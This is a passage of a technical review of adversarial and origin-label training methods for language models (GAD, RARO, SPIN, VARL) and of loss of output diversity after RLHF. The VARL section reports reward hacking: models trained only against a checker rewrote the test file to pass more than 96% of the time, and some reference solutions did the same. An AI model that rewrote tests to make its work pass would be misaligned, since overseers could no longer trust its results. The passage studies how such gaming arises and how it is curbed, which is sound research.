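The co-trained judge did better in all four comparisons, which is strong evidence against the idea that RLHF succeeded because its judge was frozen. These results don't show that frozen reward models in RLHF are as fragile as GAD's frozen discriminator. That discriminator was trained on answers from only one student, without human preferences, and never learned to rank two of the student's answers, which is all that GRPO uses it for. An RLHF reward model learns from human comparisons of answers, often from several models. Stiennon and colleagues got good summaries with frozen reward models by limiting how far they trained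 the generator.

The KL penalty does not seem to explain why GAD avoided the collapse either. The frozen run used the same GRPO objective as GAD, apparently with the same coefficient of 0.001, which is too weak to hold a student back from a large gain in reward. So GAD's stability must have come mainly from the discriminator's updates.

Updating the judge at every step is not always best, however. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a music model trained partly against a discriminator. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator takes one training step for every five the generator takes. After that, it trains only while the average reward it gives the generator's music is above a threshold. Freezing the discriminator for short periods in this way can help keep it from dominating the generator.

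Co-training also needs an outside reference to keep the judge accurate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a judge and a generator that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. GAD guards against this by including the teacher's answers in every discriminator update.

### Old problems in new reruns

GAD's results for chat did not carry over to difficult mathematics. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and the student's long-form "thinking" mode turned off. On the 2024 AIME problems, GAD raised the student's accuracy from 24.2% to 27.5%. Three methods in which the teacher graded the student's answers raised it to between 61% and 65%.

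Hong and colleagues suggest that the student started so far from the teacher that the discriminator could soon tell their answers apart easily, and then gave nearly the same score to every student answer. This would be the old problem of discriminator dominance, but they did not test the explanation directly. The comparison also favours the other methods, one of which is Hong and colleagues' own, because a teacher that grades each new answer provides far more information than a fixed set of the teacher's answers.

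Cui and colleagues measured the vanishing reward signal in GAD. They called a group of eight answers flat if its scores varied less than 15% as much as scores overall. About 8.5% of groups were flat in the early, middle and late parts of training, so the problem did not disappear as the student improved. In a flat group, GRPO's rescaling also amplifies the noise in the discriminator's scores.

The pairwise loss is part of the cause. Suppose the discriminator gives the teacher's answer a score of 2 and two student answers a score of 0 each. The average loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.127. If the discriminator instead gives the student answers −1 and +1, their mean is still 0, but the loss rises to about 0.181. Cui and colleagues prove that for any given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same.

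Real differences between answers can outweigh this pull. If the teacher typically gives one kind of answer and the student another, scoring the two kinds differently lowers the loss over many prompts, as Ma and colleagues' log-ratio result implies. But the loss never directly rewards the discriminator for ranking the student's answers well.

Sampling more answers per prompt did not solve the problem. For the smallest Llama student, going from eight to sixteen reduced the share of flat groups only from 8.0% to 6.8%. Cui and colleagues' remedy adds a term to the discriminator's loss that pushes each group's scores toward the spacing of a bell curve, then widens the gaps before GRPO uses them. This kept flat groups below 2% and raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's LMSYS score from 48.4 to 50.2, but it does not by itself guarantee that the differences in score reflect differences in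 answer quality.

### Persistent negatives

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues at Meta worked on another weakness of GAD. At every step, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student briefly stops making some mistake, examples of that mistake disappear from the discriminator's training, even though the student could easily make it again. The reward also changes after every update, a problem that freezing a reward model avoids.

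Their method, persistent negatives, keeps a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the student. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this pool, and the total amount of discriminator training stays the same. GRPO still trains the student only on its latest answers.

In Ma and colleagues' toy case, where the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and the student 20%, the ideal discriminator scores A 2.77 higher than B. Suppose the pool contains A and B equally often. Half of the discriminator's negative examples now come from the student and half from the pool, so A makes up 35% of them and B 65%. The gap becomes

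log[(0.80/0.35) / (0.20/0.65)] ≈ 2.01.

The discriminator still favours A, but its scores react less to the student's latest shift.

The pool also introduces a lag. If the student reached the correct 80% while the pool was still evenly split, A would make up 65% of the negatives, and the discriminator would still score A higher by about 0.77. This gap would close only once the pool caught up, but the delay is short because the pool covers about 16 steps. Ma and colleagues' method thus makes the discriminator somewhat slower to adapt in exchange for stability. RLHF does this to a greater degree when it freezes the reward model for a whole round.

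Persistent negatives improved on standard GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the student and the grader. The improvement appeared in all 24 combinations of two students, three graders and four sets of prompts. These combinations share prompts and students, so their results are not independent, and each method had only three training runs per student. The gain is nonetheless about as large as GAD's advantage over fine-tuning.

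Ma and colleagues also tracked the discriminator's accuracy, or how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's latest one. In one run of 748 steps, accuracy under standard GAD briefly fell below chance (50%) six times. With persistent negatives, it did so once.

The discriminator's average accuracy was about 90% with either method, far from the 50% that Goodfellow and colleagues' theory predicts at equilibrium. GAD's students improved without ever coming close to fooling the discriminator. This supports the argument in Goodfellow's tutorial that a strong discriminator is harmless if the reward has a suitable form, as GAD's raw score does.

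### RARO: a judge that reasons

GAD's discriminator reads an answer once and outputs a number. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; ICML 2026) introduced RARO, which replaces the discriminator with a critic that writes out its reasoning before it decides. RARO learns from questions paired with expert answers, without preference labels or a program to check answers.

They also offer a reason to prefer adversarial training to likelihood. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought z before its answer a, and the dataset contains only the expert's answer. The probability that the model gives this answer to a question q is

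π(a | q) = Σ_z π(a, z | q),

a sum over every possible chain of thought, which is impossible to compute. Avoiding this calculation, the advantage that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues saw in GANs for images, therefore matters for reasoning models too. RARO's derivation still starts from maximum likelihood and arrives at a reward that should rise on expert answers and fall on the model's own, so in this case the indirect route has a practical use.

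One Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters, plays both roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees the question with two answers, the expert's and the policy's, and names the one it takes for the expert's or declares a tie. GRPO trains both roles together, with these rewards in the mathematics experiments:

| Critic's decision | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
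|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure which answer is the expert's. If the policy's answer is as good as the expert's, the policy then gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. In training on mathematics problems, the critic's rate of declaring ties settled at about 70%.

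RARO also keeps a replay buffer of all past answers and draws half of the critic's comparisons from it. Ma and colleagues' pool is similar but keeps only recent answers. The KL coefficient is again 0.001. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes that TextGAIL trained its generator directly on human examples, which for a reasoning model would require the experts' chains of thought. RARO instead uses the expert answers only in the critic's comparisons.

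### RARO's results

The main test used DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, with 635 held out for testing. The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 42.3% |
| Iterative DPO, best of three rounds | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with added explanations | 48.6% |
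| Reward from the probability of the expert answer | 49.3% |
| RARO | 57.5% |
| Reward from a program that checks answers | 66.2% |

RARO achieved about 60% of the improvement that came from checking answers with a program. On a simpler puzzle, combining four numbers to make 24, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 2.0% to 54.4% with RARO and to 57.7% with a checking program.

The labels that RARO's critic learns from do not alone account for RARO's success. Cai and colleagues also trained a model on these labels with three rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate judge. In each round, they sampled one answer per question from the current model and marked the expert's answer as the better one. Accuracy after the three rounds was 36.9%, 36.5% and 32.8%, all worse than with no training.

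This doesn't isolate the effect of the co-trained critic, though. The DPO runs started from the fine-tuned model, which had learned to imitate answers without the reasoning behind them. On the number puzzle, giving a fine-tuned model more room to reason did not improve its accuracy. RARO leads the closest competitor that does reason, the model rewarded for the probability of the expert answer, by 8.2 points.

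In mathematics, expert answers are also almost always correct. When the policy's answer matches the expert's, the critic has little basis for choosing between them, so its best option is a tie. When the answers differ, the expert's is usually right, so the critic gets more reward if it can identify the correct answer. The real-versus-fake label is therefore close to a correctness label, a far better target than SeqGAN's discriminator had.

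The critic did learn to recognize good answers. Cai and colleagues had the trained model write 16 answers to each problem, then used the critic to choose among them in a knockout tournament. The critic had no expert answer to compare them against. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for a single answer to 68.4%. TextGAIL's discriminator had also learned to choose sensible story endings.

### Old failures return when a safeguard is missing

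Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning reached 35.7%.

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% | Stable |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% | – |
| No tie option | 38.6% | – |
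| No pairs (critic sees one answer) | 36.9% | Rewards varied widely |
| Critic gives no reasoning | 35.9% | Critic always declared a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Rewards oscillated, then the critic always declared a tie |

Without reasoning, the critic could not tell the two answers apart. Guessing would have earned it 0.5 on average, while a tie earned 0.55, so it declared a tie every time. Every policy answer then got the same reward of 0.6, so the policy had nothing to learn from. The reward signal vanished because the critic was too weak, but a dominant discriminator, which is too good at its task, has the same effect.

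Without pairs, the critic had to classify a single answer as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy improved, this became a guess, so two equally good answers could get rewards of 0 and 1 by chance. Pairing lets the critic compare the policy's answer with a fixed reference, the expert's answer, and the tie option lets it avoid guessing.

Removing the replay buffer brought back the cycling that Goodfellow had described in image GANs. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to swing widely. Cai and colleagues infer that the policy was rotating through tricks, returning to an old one once the critic had stopped training on examples of it. Eventually the critic collapsed and output only ties. A reward model trained on preference labels could also forget what it learned from earlier comparisons if it were retrained only on recent ones. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this in their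 online runs by retraining the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

RARO's stability required more computation. On DeepMath, a training step took 330 seconds, compared with 250 for training with a checking program. On the number puzzle, RARO also needed more steps to reach a similar accuracy, because the critic had to learn to judge before its judgments could guide training.

Even with every safeguard in place, training was less stable on poetry, where no answer is simply correct. The data were about 40,000 published poems, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote afterwards. In testing, GPT-5 also acted as the judge, and it preferred the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem to the published one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised fine-tuning. During training, however, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated. Scores on held-out prompts also oscillated,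 although they rose overall. Cai and colleagues do not yet know whether the oscillations reflect several equally good styles of poetry or the instability seen in earlier GANs.

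## SPIN and VARL: human-versus-model labels in place of preferences

GAD and RARO use no preference labels, but each needs a judge trained alongside the generator. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) has no separate judge, while VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning) keeps a co-trained discriminator and adds a check that the answer is correct. Both SPIN and VARL start from pretrained models and learn from labels that record only whether a text is a reference or the model's own. They can therefore help show what preference labels contribute.

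### How SPIN works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started from a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts with reference answers. In each round the current model, π_t, writes its own answer y′ to every prompt. A copy of it, π_θ, then learns to favour the reference answer y over y′, and this copy becomes the model for the next round. The loss is

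L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β · log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)) ) ].

This is the DPO loss with the reference answer always used as the preferred one. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which presents a training toolkit with its own implementation of SPIN, describes the two losses as identical. Unlike DPO, SPIN replaces the fixed model π_t after every round.

SPIN avoids a separate discriminator by writing the discriminator in terms of the generator. A GAN would train a discriminator f to score the references above the model's answers, then train the generator to raise f. If a KL penalty keeps the generator near π_t, the best generator π_θ is the RLHF optimum, which is proportional to π_t · exp(f/β). Solving for f gives β · log(π_θ/π_t), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If we allow only discriminators of this form, training the discriminator also produces the weights of the best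 generator against it, so SPIN needs no policy gradient.

Each round amounts to optimizing against a frozen discriminator with a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues prove that a round trained to its optimum would give

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · (p(y|x)/π_t(y|x))^(1/β),

where p is the distribution of the reference answers. In the toy case from the background section, the data contain answer A 80% of the time and the model writes it 20% of the time. With β = 1, one round brings the model to exactly 80%. With β = 5 it reaches only 30%, and with β = 0.1 it overshoots to practically 100%. The next round at β = 0.1 would overshoot even further in the other direction.

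Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in every round but the last. Their models presumably avoided these swings because each round stopped long before the optimum, after two passes through the data at a low learning rate.

### Four rounds of gains

The starting model was Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. SPIN reused 50,000 of the same prompts and answers. Chen and colleagues describe these answers as human, but OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat conversations. The labels therefore distinguished a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's, as in GAD.

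Over four rounds of SPIN, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat instead lowered the average to 57.23, so SPIN could still improve the model with this data when likelihood training no longer could. The largest gains were on grade-school mathematics (26.8 to 39.0) and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions (43.7 to 54.9). Zephyr-7B trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference labels from GPT-4 averaged 61.31, which SPIN passed in its second round.

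The gains had almost stopped by the fourth round, when the average rose by only 0.19 points. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had reached its limit. But they had also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised β from 0.1 to 5.0 for the last one, so the model could change little in that round.

The SPIN paper's examples suggest that the model learned the style of the reference answers sooner than their substance. Asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the starting model made up precise percentages, while the reference answer began by admitting that it had no current data. After SPIN, the model made the same admission. But when asked a similar question about economic growth in Horsham, the third-round model opened with the disclaimer and then gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, supposedly from a 2019 report, though the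 reference answer contained no figures.

### Later reruns

Two later papers reran SPIN for five rounds and tested it on ten benchmarks. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started from Mistral-7B, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from Zephyr-7B. The averages in the table can't be compared across columns because the benchmarks and starting models differ.

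| Round | Original study | *Triplets Better Than Pairs* | *SPACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SPIN | 58.14 | 38.56 | 48.42 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 40.07 | 48.51 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 39.84 | 47.82 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 41.14 | 49.33 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 40.92 | 48.61 |
| 5 | – | 40.62 | 48.57 |

In both reruns, the score dipped in the second round, peaked in the third and then declined. Mistral-7B had lost almost all of its gain after five rounds.

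The reruns also differ from the original study on supervised fine-tuning. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on all 200,000 UltraChat examples raised the average to 42.01, which SPIN never reached with its 50,000. With the same 50,000 examples, fine-tuning reached 40.65, half a point below SPIN's best round. If ordinary fine-tuning could still improve the model that much, SPIN's advantage over it is much smaller than the original study implied.

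Both reruns come from one research group, which was promoting its own replacements for SPIN and had little reason to tune it well. The group also trained each round only on the latest answers, whereas Chen and colleagues also kept the previous round's. This may have made training less stable, since RARO began to oscillate without its replay buffer. Exact replication would be difficult anyway. In April 2024 Chen and colleagues reported that the datasets they had released were incorrect and replaced them, and the public version of their starting model has changed since their experiments.

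### Why SPIN stops improving

*SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* both attribute the problem in the reruns to SPIN's loss. If the model's answer is identical to the reference, the two terms cancel and the loss is log 2 whatever the weights are, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Both papers infer that as the model's answers approach the references, any set of weights becomes optimal and the loss no longer guides training.

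This goes too far, because it confuses matching distributions with matching answers. Chen and colleagues prove that once the two distributions match, leaving the model unchanged minimizes the average loss. Noise is a likelier problem. When two answers are equally good, chance decides which one is the reference, and two passes over thousands of such pairs could teach the model many accidental differences. These models also probably had not caught up with their references, since GAD's discriminator could still tell teacher from student about 90% of the time.

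The group's other criticism is stronger. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the reference answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference's log-probability drops by 10 during a round and that of the model's own answer drops by 30. With β = 0.1, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.13. *SPACE* reports that in practice both answers lost probability relative to the previous model, and the model's own answer lost it faster.

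SPACE, the replacement method, classifies each answer separately as reference or generated, using the discriminator loss of the original GAN. The reference answers became more probable, and the average score on Mistral-7B rose in every round, to 52.43. In TextGAIL and GAD, a pairwise loss worked better than classifying each answer separately. These different results make sense because GAD's generator learns from the differences between scores in a group, whereas SPIN's score is the model's own log-probability, so its level matters too.

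Other fixes resemble the safeguards in earlier cases. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) found that SPIN improved with a KL penalty toward the original model and with answers drawn from a mixture of past models. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds an answer from the original model to every pair and reached 43.47 without a decline. Even without a separate discriminator, training on human-versus-model labels evidently benefits from keeping the model close to the original and reusing some earlier outputs.

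### How VARL works

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use labels of origin for a narrower purpose. Plain RLVR pays only for a correct result, however the model gets there. VARL multiplies that reward by a discriminator's verdict:

R(x, y) = C(x, y) · D(φ(y), x).

C is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's probability that the answer is human. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives, for example the finished code without the reasoning. GRPO trains the generator, and the discriminator trains alongside it on human answers and the generator's answers that passed the check.

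Multiplying the two rewards puts correctness first. Suppose the generator can cheat the check with an answer that the discriminator easily recognizes as machine-made. If the rewards were added, cheating would get about 1 + 0, while a genuine attempt that fails but looks human might get 0 + 0.5, so the generator would learn to cheat. When the rewards are multiplied, both get about 0, and only an answer that passes the check and looks human gets a high reward. In the experiments, adding the rewards worked about as well as multiplying them for fixing bugs, but much worse on a task whose check was easy to cheat.

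The product also explains why VARL uses the probability D, even though GAD did better with a raw score. Raw scores can be negative. A correct answer with a score of −2 would then receive a lower reward than a wrong answer, which receives 0, and the generator would learn to give wrong answers.

But using probabilities brings back the danger of discriminator dominance. If D is close to zero for every answer, the reward for correctness vanishes along with the reward for style. VARL therefore updates the discriminator only while its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%. The discriminator also trains for 20 steps before the generator starts. Half of its examples of generated text come from recent answers, and half from a random sample of all earlier ones.

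### Bugs, stories and a flawed checker

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. For each task, they also trained one generator with only the check and another with only the discriminator.

For bug fixing, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to repair programs that people had submitted to coding competitions. The check ran each program's tests, and the references were human-written fixes. Human fixes usually change little, so the researchers also counted the tokens each repair inserted or deleted.

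For story writing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to prompts from Reddit. No program can check a story, so Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite compared each of Llama's stories with a human story for the same prompt, and Llama's story "passed" if Gemini preferred it. GPT-5.5 did the final grading, to reduce the risk that the generator scored well only by fitting Gemini's preferences.

The third task was Countdown-Code, in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, its solution and the test that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The model trained on this task was the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the references, and 10% of them cheated by rewriting the test.

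| Task | Check only (RLVR) | Discriminator only | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Accuracy similar to VARL's, but whole programs rewritten | Small edits, no gain in accuracy | Accuracy up from 50% to 65%, with small edits |
| Story writing | Win rate slightly above VARL's, in a narrow style | Close to human style, marginal gain in win rate | Win rate against human stories up from 2% to 22%, close to human style |
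| Countdown-Code | Nearly always cheats | Little cheating, no meaningful gain in accuracy | True accuracy up from 20% to 60%, with 1% cheating |

The story results show how the discriminator discourages habits. More than half of the check-only model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. An ideal discriminator that looked only at tone would put the probability that a human wrote an ominous story at no more than 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. The reward for a habit therefore falls as the generator repeats it more often.

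The same thing seems to have happened with cheating on Countdown-Code. VARL's generator began to cheat at around step 30, but the rate then fell to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as a sign of machine output. An ideal discriminator would have stopped discouraging cheating once the rate fell to 10%, the rate among the references, so the final rate of 1% is lower than the theory guarantees. They don't claim that VARL will always prevent reward hacking, and a discriminator could hardly prevent it if most of the references cheated.

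### What labels of origin taught on their own

With only the discriminator, the generators picked up the style of the references and very little else. This is surprising for bug fixing, because the human fixes were correct and the model's accuracy probably wasn't much above its starting 50%. A discriminator that could recognize a working program would have had a good way to tell the two sources apart. Damani and colleagues point out that its reward would then have acted as a correctness check, and accuracy would have risen.

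This limit may come from the discriminator as much as from the labels. Human-versus-model labels train a discriminator to use whatever difference it can detect most easily. VARL's discriminator scores a program in a single pass, without running the code or reasoning about it, so it can detect the size of an edit more easily than a bug that may take several steps to find. RARO's reasoning critic, trained with the same kind of label, did learn to pick out correct mathematics solutions.

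When the discriminator read full stories, it relied heavily on length, the easiest difference between human and model stories to detect. The generator's story lengths then swung back and forth, and it scored lower on the check. Damani and colleagues instead had Gemini summarize each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and showed the discriminator only the summary. This made training steadier and raised rewards.

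The summaries hid the length, but they also evaluated the stories. Gemini was instructed to point out plot holes and say whether the story was novel or clichéd, so the discriminator's input was a short review. The marginal gain in win rate therefore came from human-versus-model labels combined with another model's assessments of quality, which makes it even less impressive.

### Why the KL penalty did not prevent cheating

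Damani and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could replace the discriminator by training the fine-tuned models with the check as the only reward and β set to 0, 0.001 or 0.01. On Countdown-Code, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every setting, compared with 1% for VARL. On stories, the strongest penalty kept the output somewhat closer to human writing, but less close than VARL did, and it limited the gain in win rate.

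Their explanation is that the penalty works token by token, whereas cheating and style are properties of a whole answer. A cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one, so its divergence stays low.

This needs a qualification, because the token-level terms add up to the divergence for the whole answer. A simpler reason, by rough arithmetic, may be that the penalty was small relative to the reward. The fine-tuned model had learned from references that cheated 10% of the time. If it cheated about as often, switching to cheating every time would add log(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats, of divergence. At β = 0.01, that would reduce a reward of 1 by 0.023.

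A much larger β might not have helped. If the model starts by solving 20% of the puzzles, learning to solve all of them requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.2), or about 1.6 nats. The penalty measures how unusual an answer was for the starting model, and honest solutions were almost as unusual as cheating, so a β strong enough to prevent cheating would also have held back honest solutions. The discriminator could tell the two apart because it compared each answer with the references, most of which were honest.

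In exchange, VARL is less stable to train. Damani and colleagues write that they "minimized it through engineering effort but did not eliminate it", and attribute the instability to a reward that keeps changing. For stories they also kept a small KL penalty, because Llama models did not train stably without one.

### What a judgment of quality adds

The story experiment comes close to a direct test of preference labels. Gemini's labels are based on quality, even though they come from a model, while the discriminator's labels record only whether a human or a model wrote the text. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned Llama model and used the same prompts and GRPO. Training on Gemini's labels raised the win rate to just over 22%, while training on the discriminator's labels barely changed it. Gemini had an advantage because it was already a capable critic, whereas the discriminator had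 to learn its task from scratch. GPT-5.5 may also share some of Gemini's biases.

At the start, GPT-5.5 preferred the human story about 98% of the time, so "human" and "better" were nearly the same label. But human and generated stories differ in many ways besides quality, and a discriminator can use any of them. When a person instead compares two texts by the same model, as in some of Stiennon and colleagues' data, authorship can't help predict the choice, so the reward model has to find features that people care about.

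Preference labels can also rank the model's answer above the reference, which human-versus-model labels never do. This matters more as the model improves. People preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF models to the reference summaries more often than not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of references limits how far SPIN can improve a model. When they trained their final SPIN model further with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels, its average benchmark score rose from 63.16 to 64.05, and its TruthfulQA score alone rose by 5 points.

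Below that ceiling, labels of origin can be enough. They worked in GAD and the original SPIN study, where the references came from a much stronger model, and in VARL, where a separate reward covered quality. They worked badly when the model had to infer correctness from them without a judge that could recognize correct answers. RARO's baseline of repeated DPO, which is close to SPIN, left a mathematics model worse than before training.

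Human preferences also influenced the successful cases, but earlier, when someone chose the references. Damani and colleagues kept only the Reddit stories that had scored well with readers. OpenAI had presumably trained the models behind UltraChat on human preferences.

A model can learn to favor the answers people prefer without seeing the ones they rejected. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers and trained only on the preferred answers. On new pairs, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning gave the rejected answer the higher probability on average. Models trained with two methods that contrasted the preferred answers with the model's own samples, one of them closely related to SPIN, gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

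## Loss of diversity in models trained with RLHF

Mode collapse, one of the three recurring failures of GAN training, persisted when a reward model replaced the discriminator. Chatbots give a much narrower range of answers than the pretrained models they were built from. But part of this narrowing happens before any reinforcement learning, and the loss of diversity matters less for an assistant than it did for a text GAN.

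### Sixteen summaries of the same post

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early, careful measurement of this loss in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using the same data and β (0.05) as Stiennon and colleagues. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the supervised model, and another 16 from the RLHF model, all at temperature 1.

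Three scores measured how varied each set of 16 summaries was. The first counted distinct word sequences, the second converted the summaries into vectors to measure how far apart they were in meaning, and the third measured how often they contradicted one another. The RLHF model's summaries were much less varied than the supervised model's on the first two scores, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

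Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts to see whether RLHF gives a model one style for everything. They found only a small loss of diversity across posts. The reward model alone can't explain this loss, because best-of-16 sampling with a reward model was at least as varied across posts as the supervised model on the first two scores. Something about the policy gradient training must have contributed.

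Raising the KL coefficient β made the summaries both worse and less varied. This is puzzling because the formula for the RLHF optimum implies that a larger β pulls the model back toward the supervised one. The training process may therefore reduce diversity beyond what the formula implies. One possible cause is the peakiness effect, which Choshen and colleagues had seen even with a constant reward.

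The result covers one task with short outputs. Early tests on general instructions showed no clear difference in diversity, which Kirk and colleagues attribute to scores designed for single sentences. Although the RLHF model was less diverse, GPT-4 judged its summaries better than the supervised model's, measured by how often each beat the references. This held even on news articles, which the RLHF model had not trained on. A later study, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during RLHF.

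### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 finished chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about wealth and self-help, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

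Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and roughly a length, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using answers from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling rule meant to increase variety. The convergence is real, but it looks a good deal smaller against this more suitable baseline.

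The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, with some answers offering several metaphors. A river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two main clusters. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

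People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does this often may just be imitating them. Nobody knows how often people would choose the river in the same test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Both studies measure how repetitive chatbots are, but neither compares a model before and after RLHF, so they don't show which part of the training causes the repetition.

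### Supervised fine-tuning narrows the output first

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. Karouzos et al. tested 13 copies with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, sampling 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

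| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both full pipelines. Maximum likelihood training preserves the diversity of its data, but the Think model's data were 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of what had been restored.

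Too much fine-tuning narrows a model further. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), a heavily fine-tuned model had an average token entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 for a moderately fine-tuned one. Its accuracy on mathematics problems was slightly higher with one attempt (15.8% against 15.2%), but it gained less from several attempts (11.2 points against 15.3). The earlier *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based stages affect diversity differently.

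These results don't contradict Kirk and colleagues, who measured only the diversity that RLHF removed from an already fine-tuned model. But Olmo 3 is an imperfect guide to RLHF, because its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. DPO is the only stage in the table that learns from preferences.

Some of the lost variety is harmless because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers, which are varied too. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only, to separate real narrowing from the removal of errors. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

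On story prompts, the Think model scored much higher than the pretrained model for variety of wording (0.80 against 0.23) but much lower for variety of meaning (0.20 against 0.54).

### What the RLHF objective does to equally good answers

The second cause lies in the objective itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a narrow model is often exactly what RLHF's formula asks for. Dividing the optimal probability of one answer by that of another gives

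π∗(y₁) / π∗(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

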